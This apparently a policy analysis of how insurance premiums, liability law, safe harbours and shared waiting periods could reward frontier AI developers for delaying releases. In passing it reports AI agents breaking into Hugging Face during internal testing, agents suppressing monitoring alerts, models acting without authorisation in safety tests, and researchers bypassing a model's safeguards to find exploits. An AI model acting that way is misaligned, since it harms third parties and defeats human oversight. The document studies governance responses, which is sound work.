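AI developers do have near misses. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety tests. An insurer could track whether that 8% rises or falls, but could not easily convert it into the chance of a $500 billion disaster, because nobody knows how many such incidents happen for each catastrophe. Nuclear insurers faced a similar problem and still estimated the risk of a serious accident better than an early government study did.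 A rough price may therefore be useful for AI too, though one success in another industry is weak evidence for that.

Claims may also arrive together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million loss. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, $200 million will cover the claims in more than 99.8% of years. If all the businesses rely on the same AI model and a fault in it would hit them all, the insurer still expects to pay $100 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

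Insurers call such losses correlated, and they are one reason insurers set low coverage limits for AI. CSIS proposes that the federal government cover the largest ones, above a layer paid for by the industry. A July report by 37 authors, including AIUC staff and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, suggested about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Government money above the industry pool would help victims, but it would give developers no reason to wait unless what they paid for it depended on their risk.

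### How large a discount would have to be

None of the AI insurance policies described above has a lower premium for a later or narrower release. In principle, an insurer could quote a developer one premium for launching immediately and a lower one for launching after specified tests and repairs.

In the worked example, waiting cuts the probability of a disaster by one percentage point. If the insurer passes on the whole benefit, the developer saves 1% of its policy limit. It needs to save $200 million. The table shows what different amounts of cover would achieve.

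| Cover | Limit | Share of a $500 billion disaster | Premium saved by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC's largest policy | $50 million | 0.01% | $0.5 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover | $300 million | 0.06% | $3 million |
| A pool the size of the nuclear industry's | $16 billion | 3.2% | $160 million |
| A pool in the low tens of billions | $20 billion | 4% | $200 million |
| Complete cover | $500 billion | 100% | $5 billion |

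Current policies are therefore far too small to change a release date, but an insurer would not have to cover the whole disaster to do so. About $20 billion in coverage would be enough if the insurer priced the delay correctly.

That amount of cover would also create little moral hazard for the largest disasters. If a developer with $50 billion in assets and a $20 billion policy caused $500 billion of damage, it would still lose all its assets, so it would have as much reason to prevent the disaster as it did without insurance. Moral hazard would be greater for smaller accidents, because the same policy would pay half the cost of a $40 billion accident unless it had a large deductible.

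The premium looks affordable for a large developer. Before the insurer's expenses and profit, $20 billion of cover would cost $400 million if the risk of disaster were 2%, and $200 million if the delay cut that risk to 1%. Anthropic's first-half revenue was $16.3 billion, so $400 million would be about 1.2% of its annual revenue at that rate.

The weak point is the insurer's estimate of how much a delay reduces the risk. If the insurer believed six weeks of testing would cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, the discount on $20 billion of cover would be $20 million, and the developer would release the model without waiting. Insurers tend to charge well above the expected loss for rare disasters, which would make the discount larger. If they charged twice the expected loss, $10 billion of cover would be enough to produce the same discount as $20 billion priced at the expected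 loss.

A developer that delayed a release would save on premiums even without a special discount. If the insurer charged $400 million for each year that the model was on sale, a six-week delay would save $46 million, less than a quarter of the shortfall. Trout mostly sets aside the difference between care and activity level, reasoning that an insurer that can make firms more careful can usually also affect how much they do. Because the saving would cover so little of the shortfall, this seems too optimistic for a race, in which a firm that delays loses its lead as well as some sales.

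A narrower release would need a similar design. Insurers often base liability premiums on a company's sales. If the premium were 1% of sales, a developer that served only vetted customers, and so cut its weekly sales from $50 million to $10 million, would save $400,000 a week in premiums but lose $40 million in sales. The insurer would have to base the premium on risk instead, and give a large discount when a model's main danger came from users the developer had turned away.

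The policy would also have to cover training and internal use, which is when the Hugging Face break-in happened. A discount that depended only on the public launch date could reward a developer for withholding a dangerous model from the public while using it internally every day.

### Applying the five tests to a mutual

A mutual insurer that developers had to join could observe their restraint better than any customer or shareholder, because it could demand launch plans and test results before agreeing a price. When insurers lack that access, restraint can make insurance harder to get. An analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS, found that insurers could not properly judge models such as Mythos because Anthropic restricted who could use them, which left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Embedded evaluators could help if developers let them share their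 findings with the insurer.

A lower premium would be a large enough reward for restraint only if the policy provided tens of billions in cover, which nobody sells today. The reward could come quickly, because the developer would pay the lower premium when it launched the model. An insurer that adjusted its prices only once a year would often be too late.

The mutual could make its discount harder to game by basing it on test results and repairs instead of the announced launch date. It would probably need an exemption from some competition law because its owners are rivals. It would also need independent inspectors, because in a mutual run by five developers, four might exaggerate the danger of the leader's new model to give themselves time to catch up. The mutual could raise its prices after a developer had delayed a launch, unless it had fixed the discount in advance.

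An insurer has a reason to protect third parties, but only up to the policy limit. If the limit is $20 billion, the insurer loses the same amount in a $20 billion accident as in a $500 billion one, so it would spend too little on preventing the larger disaster. It also loses nothing from harm for which no court would hold the developer liable, so its premiums can reward waiting only to the extent that the developer would be liable for going ahead. When Anthropic delayed its next training run in November, *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) suggested that the company's position on liability might matter most to insurers.

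## Liability and safe harbours for frontier AI

In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) warned a panel advising California that insurance does little without liability. If courts rarely make developers pay for harm, premiums stop reflecting the danger, even where the law requires developers to buy insurance.

### What people can sue a developer for

Congress has passed no general law on who pays when an AI model causes harm, so American courts mostly apply ordinary state law. A plaintiff can argue that the developer was negligent, sold a defective product or misled customers about its safety. A state attorney general can also allege a public nuisance, which is conduct that endangers the public as a whole.

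Since January 2026, a developer in California can't avoid liability by arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case.

Negligence law could in principle apply to a hasty launch. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 ruling that a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached the duty of care, although most tugs had none. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend a week of testing by showing that its rivals also tested for a week. Voluntary safety standards can also serve as evidence of reasonable care. If a respected standard required developers to delay a launch in certain circumstances, a court might treat waiting as part of reasonable care.

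### The main cases

| Case | Main allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT falsely accused a radio host of embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A chatbot contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | Settled in January 2026 |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Anthropic copied pirated books | Settled for $1.5 billion in 2025 |
| Florida v. OpenAI | OpenAI misled the public and released ChatGPT carelessly | Pending since June 2026 |
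| LASST v. OpenAI | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Pending since September 2026 |
| Eight states v. OpenAI (separate suits) | OpenAI made false claims about safety | Pending since October 2026 |
| California v. OpenAI | OpenAI's unsafe development is a public nuisance | Pending since November 2026 |

*Garcia* came closest to setting a rule for chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The case settled before trial, with Google, another defendant, joining the settlement, so no appeal court has ruled on the judge's reasoning.

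OpenAI faces most of the recent suits. By September 2026, more than 50 blamed ChatGPT for psychological harm, injury or death (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). Survivors of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, had just filed 30 of them.

### Has anyone paid for releasing a model too early?

No ruling or settlement appears to have depended on when a model was released. *Bartz* was about how Anthropic obtained books, and *Walters* was about a false statement. The *Garcia* settlement terms are confidential, but the claims were mainly about the app's design and warnings.

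Plaintiffs do allege hasty releases. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025, claiming that it had squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to launch ahead of Google. The eight states accuse OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next with too little testing, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). In its complaint, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs blames the "careless introduction of ChatGPT" on OpenAI's wish to win the AI race.

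A claim that a company released a chatbot too early is hard to win. The plaintiff would have to show that longer testing would have revealed the fault and that the company would then have fixed it. Arguing that the chatbot should have ended a conversation about suicide is simpler, because a jury can decide that without considering the launch date. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore have a reason to argue that the developer was careless, even when they think it should have delayed the release.

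Florida has asked for something closer to compulsory restraint. In September it sought a temporary order to stop OpenAI building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The attorney general argued that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

### The position in the EU

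The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people prove claims over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The European Parliament declined to challenge the withdrawal, according to the Tech Policy Press article *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

A revised Product Liability Directive covers part of the gap. It applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers must pay for injuries caused by a defect even if they weren't at fault. A court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

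But only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use the directive. A developer can also avoid liability if scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, which may often be true of a new model. EU countries can remove that defence in some circumstances.

### Making developers pay for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants AI developers to face greater liability. American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which remain risky however careful people are. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues that the law could treat training and deploying advanced AI the same way. This would encourage restraint as well as care, as strict liability does for Shavell's taxi drivers. The draft SAFE AI Act would move in this direction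 by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

Even under strict liability, a company can't pay more than it has. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, after small accidents that could have been catastrophes. The developer would then pay for the risk it took while it still has the money.

The developer in the worked example has $50 billion and could cause a $500 billion disaster, leaving $450 billion that nobody could collect. Suppose 100 small accidents, such as an AI agent escaping and damaging another company's servers, happen for every such disaster. A court would add a hundredth of the $450 billion, or $4.5 billion, to the damages for each small accident.

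Suppose also that launching now carries a 2% chance of disaster and an expected two small accidents, and that six weeks of repairs would halve both. Waiting would save the developer an expected $4.5 billion in punitive damages, plus the $500 million it would save in ordinary liability anyway. That $5 billion total is what waiting would save a developer that could pay for the whole disaster.

The weak point is the assumption of 100 small accidents per disaster, because nobody knows the true figure. But even inaccurate awards could change the developer's decision. If courts set them 20 times too low, waiting would still save the developer an extra $225 million, slightly more than its $200 million shortfall. Awards set 20 times too high would bankrupt the developer after one small accident and could stop it from releasing models worth having.

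A developer might also prevent small accidents without reducing the chance of a large one, for example by blocking only the crude break-ins that victims notice. Weil would therefore have courts award the most damages for accidents whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk. To do this, a court would have to understand how each accident relates to that risk.

Weil and Arnold compare liability to a carbon price. They argue that governments can't tax AI risk directly because nobody can measure it in advance, whereas a court can wait for harm to happen. But a court that awards damages for a near miss still has to estimate how likely a catastrophe was. It has more evidence than a tax authority would have had beforehand, but its estimate could still be badly wrong.

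American law also limits punitive damages. Courts usually require malice or recklessness, and in 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that few awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional. A $4.5 billion award for a $10 million accident would be 450 times the loss. The Court has let juries consider the harm that misconduct could have caused. But in 2007 it barred them from punishing a company for injuries to people outside the case, who would include nearly all the potential victims of an AI catastrophe.

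### Protecting certified developers

A safe harbour shields a firm from some liability if the firm meets stated safety conditions. Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI policy in 2025, proposed one that year in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Under his plan, a government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers, probably once a year. Developers could choose whether to take part. If a customer misused a certified developer's model to hurt someone, the victim could not sue the developer.

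A developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could withdraw a developer's certificate. The commission could withdraw the private body's licence, which would end the protection of every developer that body had certified. Ball hopes that competition between private bodies would keep their standards up to date, though Weil's warning about lenient certifiers applies to these bodies too.

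Ball compares AI to the telephone. Victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he thinks a general-purpose technology needs similar protection. But a phone company can't easily tell a fraudulent call from an honest one, while an AI developer can train its model to refuse some dangerous requests. The comparison therefore fits ordinary misuse better than a request to design a weapon.

Several bills offer comparable protection:

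- California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given developers certified by private bodies a defence against some injury claims. It stalled that year.
- The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would shield developers from some suits over mistakes by professionals, such as doctors, who use their AI. The developer would have to publish technical documentation and keep it up to date.
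- Illinois's SB 3444, introduced in 2026, would shield a frontier developer from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion of damage. The developer would have to publish safety reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

### When a safe harbour makes a firm wait

The effect of a safe harbour depends on whether the firm can qualify without delaying deployment. The table applies four rules to the worked example, in which a six-week delay costs $700 million and cuts the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%.

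| Rule | Expected liability if it sells now | Expected liability if it waits | Gain or loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $1 billion | $500 million | −$200 million |
| Safe harbour for passing tests that take six weeks | $1 billion | $0 | +$300 million |
| Safe harbour for publishing a document now | $0 | $0 | −$700 million |
| Strict liability plus Weil's punitive damages | $10 billion | $5 billion | +$4.3 billion |

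Liability protection makes delaying a launch profitable for a developer that would otherwise lose money by waiting, provided the protection requires the delay. If the developer only has to publish a document, waiting loses it more than it would with no protection at all, because it would also be protected if it launched immediately. The Illinois bill is close to this second kind, since a developer can publish its reports and launch right away.

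Under Ball's plan, a private body certifies the company, so a certified developer has the same protection from liability whether it launches a model in June or August. The plan would reward waiting only if the body's standards required developers to hold back a model until it passed certain tests. Ball also suggests the option of weakening or removing the protection above a threshold such as $500 million in property damage, which would give developers more reason to fear the largest disasters.

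A safe harbour is also worth no more to a developer than the liability it removes. A developer has little reason to delay a launch to gain protection if courts would rarely hold it responsible for a customer's crime anyway. Ball's safe harbour therefore works best where liability law is already strict, although Ball and Weil disagree about how strict the law should be.

The reward would deny victims any compensation. In the second row of the table, a 1% chance of disaster remains even though the developer waits. Weil and Arnold argue that complying with a standard should count only as evidence of reasonable care, as it already does. They warn that protecting developers from liability in return for publishing information or accepting audits would leave them little reason to do more than the standard requires.

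### Proof, slow courts and other people's crimes

Causation may be hard to prove. If a terrorist uses several models to plan an attack, investigators may never learn which one mattered. If courts could identify the responsible developer only half the time, waiting would save the developer in the example $250 million instead of $500 million. Weil and Arnold expect that people will usually be able to trace AI harm to a particular system. That is plausible for a rogue agent, since OpenAI announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. It is less plausible when the harm comes from advice that a criminal read months earlier.

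Courts are also slow. If damages are due five years after an accident, discounting at 10% a year reduces the $500 million saving to about $310 million. Weil and Arnold see an advantage in the delay, because a court that decides after the harm has more facts than a regulator writing rules in advance. Those facts help the court decide fairly, but the delay still weakens the deterrent for managers who care mainly about the next few months.

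Misuse raises a further problem because someone other than the developer committed the crime. A woman suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University claims that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if they failed to secure their plants, and argue for a similar duty for AI developers. A court could apply that principle to a developer that left out a reasonable safeguard, without making it liable for every crime involving a chatbot.

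Developers of open-weight models may escape liability altogether. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't see how they use it, and a small or foreign developer may have no assets that an American court can seize. Stricter liability for American companies could therefore push dangerous users towards less careful suppliers. Courts can still reach businesses that host or sell services built on open-weight models. The EU directive also lets injured people claim against an importer when the manufacturer is outside the EU, though it exempts free software supplied non-commercially. These measures would not affect a criminal who runs a downloaded model at home.

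### What firms would rather not know

Liability can also discourage a developer from looking for danger. Months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI closed the shooter's account over violent conversations and debated whether to tell the police. It decided not to, and she opened another account. Dupré reports that the survivors are now using what OpenAI knew against it. A company that had never monitored its users could have argued more easily that it knew nothing.

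The states' lawsuits, which cite OpenAI's own admissions about rogue agents, may similarly lead the next developer that discovers such behaviour to publish less about it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also pointed to OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

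Kierans and colleagues think careful records can instead reduce a developer's liability by showing that it took risks seriously. Both effects are plausible, because records help a developer that acted on a warning and hurt one that ignored it. A developer that expects to launch despite a warning would therefore prefer not to have records. Compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers would make it harder for developers to stay ignorant of dangers. Courts could also impose heavier damages on a company that had concealed a danger.

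### Models with no customers

Liability matters most for models that a developer uses only internally, because customers can't refuse to buy them. But product liability usually applies only to products that a company sells or distributes. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, so the people suing over it have had to use other laws.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed the first of these suits. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by disabling the safeguards on its agents and giving the agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended. LASST claims it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident. It wants a court order against such practices rather than damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit",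 Bot Mutiny reports.

Iowa's suit includes a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. California went furthest, alleging that OpenAI "knowingly tested a dangerous product" without proper oversight, according to Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that California had singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found.

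A win for California would show that a developer can be held responsible for how it tests a model that is not for sale. But the profit from a test may be hard to calculate. An order that binds only OpenAI would also leave its rivals free to continue, so OpenAI could still lose its lead by testing more slowly. Damages would put pressure on developers more evenly if they all expected to pay after a similar accident.

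### What the developers want

Developers disagreed about liability long before these suits. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. Anthropic wanted the bill to rely less on enforcement before any harm occurred and more on making companies pay for harm afterwards. In 2026 OpenAI supported the Illinois bill that would shield developers from liability for disasters, while Anthropic opposed it.

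Anthropic's position is less clear in the federal bill that it circulated to members of Congress and *Politico* published in October. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote that the draft preserves state common law on liability, including negligence, and that its threshold for defining catastrophic risk "does not absolve companies of liability". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* but accuses Anthropic of putting its business interests first.

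Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the same draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Victims could still sue for damages after a disaster, but a state would find it harder to stop a model beforehand. The threat of a court order matters more than the threat of damages when a developer couldn't pay for a disaster. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the wording on state law, including the states' role in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down.

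After California sued, OpenAI told reporters that it wanted "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry", a position compatible with either stricter liability or a safe harbour.

### How the two designs do on the five tests

A court is better placed than a customer to judge whether a developer has shown restraint, because it can order the developer to hand over test results and launch plans. But it can do this only after somebody sues. A certifier that reviewed each model could see the same evidence before launch.

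Both designs could offer a large enough reward, as the table shows, but current law probably doesn't. Courts have not yet made a developer pay for a rogue agent, and nobody knows how much they would award.

Injured people have a good reason to sue, but a near miss may not injure anyone badly enough to justify the cost of a lawsuit. Punitive damages would give lawyers a reason to bring such cases. A legislature that grants a safe harbour gives up victims' claims rather than its own money, so it may offer firms too much protection in return for too little safety.

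A safe harbour can reward a developer on the day it launches. Liability encourages restraint before launch only if the managers who set the date expect to pay damages later, and a founder who expects to be either far richer or bankrupt in five years may not care.

A developer can game a safe harbour by choosing an easy standard, and can limit what it learns about its system's risks in order to avoid liability. Congress could also remove the reward for waiting by overriding state liability law after a cautious developer had given up its lead. Congress limited liability for nuclear operators and vaccine makers when it wanted their products, so AI developers have some reason to expect similar protection.

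## Approval rules and shared waiting periods for AI

A safe harbour rewards a developer for waiting by reducing its potential legal liability. If the law makes rivals wait too, the developer loses less by waiting and may not need a reward.

### Why waiting is cheaper when rivals must wait

Much of the cost of waiting comes from the risk that a rival will take the lead. In the worked example, that risk accounts for $400 million of the $700 million cost. A rule that binds every rival would remove it, leaving the developer $200 million better off for waiting.

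That result holds only if the rule binds most of the competition. Suppose rivals outside the rule account for a share u of the risk that the developer loses its lead. Waiting then costs $300 million + u × $400 million, which is less than the $500 million saved in liability only if u is below one half. If most of that risk comes from foreign companies or firms that cheat, the developer still needs a reward for waiting.

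The design of the rule also affects who keeps the lead. If each company must wait 60 days after finishing a model, a developer two months ahead keeps that lead. If regulators instead block the most capable model until its safeguards improve, a rival can catch up in the meantime, although it will then face the same test.

The example also assumes strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer would lose $300 million by waiting even if every rival had to wait too, so it would wait only because the law required it.

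A common rule doesn't protect a firm that waits longer than the rule requires. Rivals can deploy during the extra time, so the firm again risks losing its lead.

### The bills in Congress and the White House Accord

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and that none would override stronger state laws.

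| Bill | Status | Who would check models | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Put forward by Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verifiers | Blocking dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Sen. Adam Schiff on 3 December | Independent verifiers | Approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Safety standards, blocked releases and limits on the growth of capabilities |

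The original FRONTIER Act had three sponsors from each party, and the House referred it to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill would have created an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license the verifiers and receive incident reports, with 180 days to write the main rules (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original bill, has not formally joined Trahan's revision.

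In a news release, Schiff promised oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Requiring a licence to release a model would stop a careless rival from selling first, but it would not by itself stop that rival from using an unreleased model to build the next one.

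Under the SAFE AI Act draft, evaluators would test models before a company deployed them, whether internally or externally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". It could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft adds these powers to its rule on developer liability. In an outline published on 19 November, the sponsors also promised civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

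The emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, companies would not face most of its rules until September 2028. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is already in effect but is voluntary. In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards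 for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Neither deadline requires companies to delay a model, so neither protects a cautious developer's lead. If Congress later required a shared waiting period, however, the auditors could check whether companies were observing it.

### A wait before a model helps build its successor

In November, Amodei proposed a narrower rule, under which developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve the next one. A government agency could extend the wait. The aim is to prevent recursive self-improvement from going ahead without human involvement or understanding.

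Suppose a company finishes model B in January, when its researchers are using model A to write code and run experiments. Under a 60-day wait before internal use, they would keep using A until March. The company could still sell B in the meantime if it met the other rules, so the wait would have little effect on immediate sales. The main drawback would be slower research, which puts the company's lead at risk. A common rule would remove that risk by making competitors wait too.

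Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period on its own. Staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time (Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Its rivals have made no matching commitment. The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

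Two estimates suggest that the waiting periods would provide months of extra time at most. Both use a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not independent.

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
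| 60 days | About 2 months for 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The middle two columns come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and the last from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, a 60-day wait would add about a third of a year.

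Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, harshly criticizes the 14-day wait. He supposes that six more generations of models remain once AI self-improvement takes off. Six waits would then add only 12 weeks, even if researchers made no progress during them.

A company might also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Ten successive improvements of 3% make a model 34% better, but each one might be too small to count as "significantly greater capabilities". Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. A regulator could mostly close this loophole by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait.

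Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A regulator can measure computing power more easily than it can judge whether a model is significantly better, though companies could still make more progress with the same amount. Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how far AI systems develop their successors on their own. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support tools for pacing automated AI development.

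### What happened to Claude Fable 5

The government has already interrupted frontier model sales without any of these laws. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, it received an export control directive barring foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to the company statement quoted by Willison (2026).

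Although the order did not ban the models for Americans, Anthropic disabled them for everybody because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account, though only from the company's side. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit.

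Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after nearly three weeks.

The order let rivals keep selling models that, according to Anthropic's evidence, could do the same thing, so it was not a shared rule. Such an order puts the whole burden of a delay on one company and may discourage it from inviting outsiders to look for faults. Anthropic afterwards asked for rules "applied equally across frontier model developers". Equal treatment would clearly serve its commercial interests, but there is also a clear safety argument for it.

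### Adding rewards from drugs and aviation

An approval system could also reward developers that do more than the minimum. None of the three bills appears to include such a reward, but drug and aviation regulators have used several.

Regulators could give developers wider permissions after a good safety record, just as airlines with good records are allowed to fly farther from an airport. A developer might first sell a model to vetted customers, then to the public, and finally let it act online without supervision. Regulators would need a common definition of an incident, such as an agent entering a computer system without permission, and an accurate count of the tasks performed. To be 95% confident that incidents happen less than once in 100,000 tasks, they would need to see about 300,000 tasks without an incident.

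Popular models could reach that number quickly. But nobody knows how well small incidents predict disasters, and a new model may behave differently from the one the record covers. So some of the record would have to belong to the company, as an airline's maintenance record does. Regulators should also count supervised use by a few customers, so that a developer doesn't have to launch widely just to build a record.

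Regulators could offer faster review to companies that test more. Suppose an approval normally takes 60 days, but a developer that has done an extra 30 days of approved tests gets an answer in 30. Its model reaches the market on the same day as it would have without the extra tests. The public gains only if those tests find faults that the longer review would have missed.

To find out, the agency would have to record the serious faults that each developer's tests missed and give a random sample of fast-tracked models a full review. It would also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework that would let developers release a model if CAISI missed its testing deadline. Under that rule, an overworked agency would let models through untested.

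A protected period of sale suits AI least well. A drug regulator can identify a generic copy by its active ingredient, but rival AI models are separate products with overlapping abilities. An AI regulator would have to decide which models were similar enough to keep off the market and estimate how much extra profit the protection brought. If protection raised the example developer's weekly profit from $50 million to $75 million, it would have to last eight weeks to cover a $200 million shortfall.

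Protecting the first company to pass would also increase the value of being first (V in the waiting condition) and so intensify the race. A government could instead protect a company only against models trained on the outputs of its own model, since those models are the nearest equivalent to generic drugs. Enforcing this would require proving where a rival's training data came from.

### Foreign developers and hidden use

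Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If a 60-day wait delayed American progress by 126 days, it would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead. American law could stop foreign companies from selling unapproved models in the United States, but it could not easily stop them from training models at home.

Amodei's answer is to tighten export controls on China and negotiate with it. He notes that the White House has already arranged an incident hotline with Beijing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research now and try to negotiate one. The two disagree mainly about how long safety research will take, which no bill can settle. A short wait is easier to defend against the China objection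 but would reduce the risk less.

Even at a domestic company, an engineer could start using a new model for banned research without anyone outside noticing. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. If 1% of a model's internal tasks broke the rule, an evaluator who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. That assumes the company hands over complete records and that evaluators can tell safety research from work that also makes models more capable. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, adds that Anthropic chooses its evaluators and writes their contracts.

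### Capture, competition law and delayed benefits

Large companies may shape the rules to suit themselves. A per-model wait preserves the leader's advantage, so the leader has a reason to support it. Hashim argues that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. Amodei's November principles are tougher. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, let states go further in most areas, and leave companies liable for harm even if they complied with the rules. Mowshowitz strongly supports keeping that liability. Lawmakers can test Amodei's sincerity by writing those terms into a bill.

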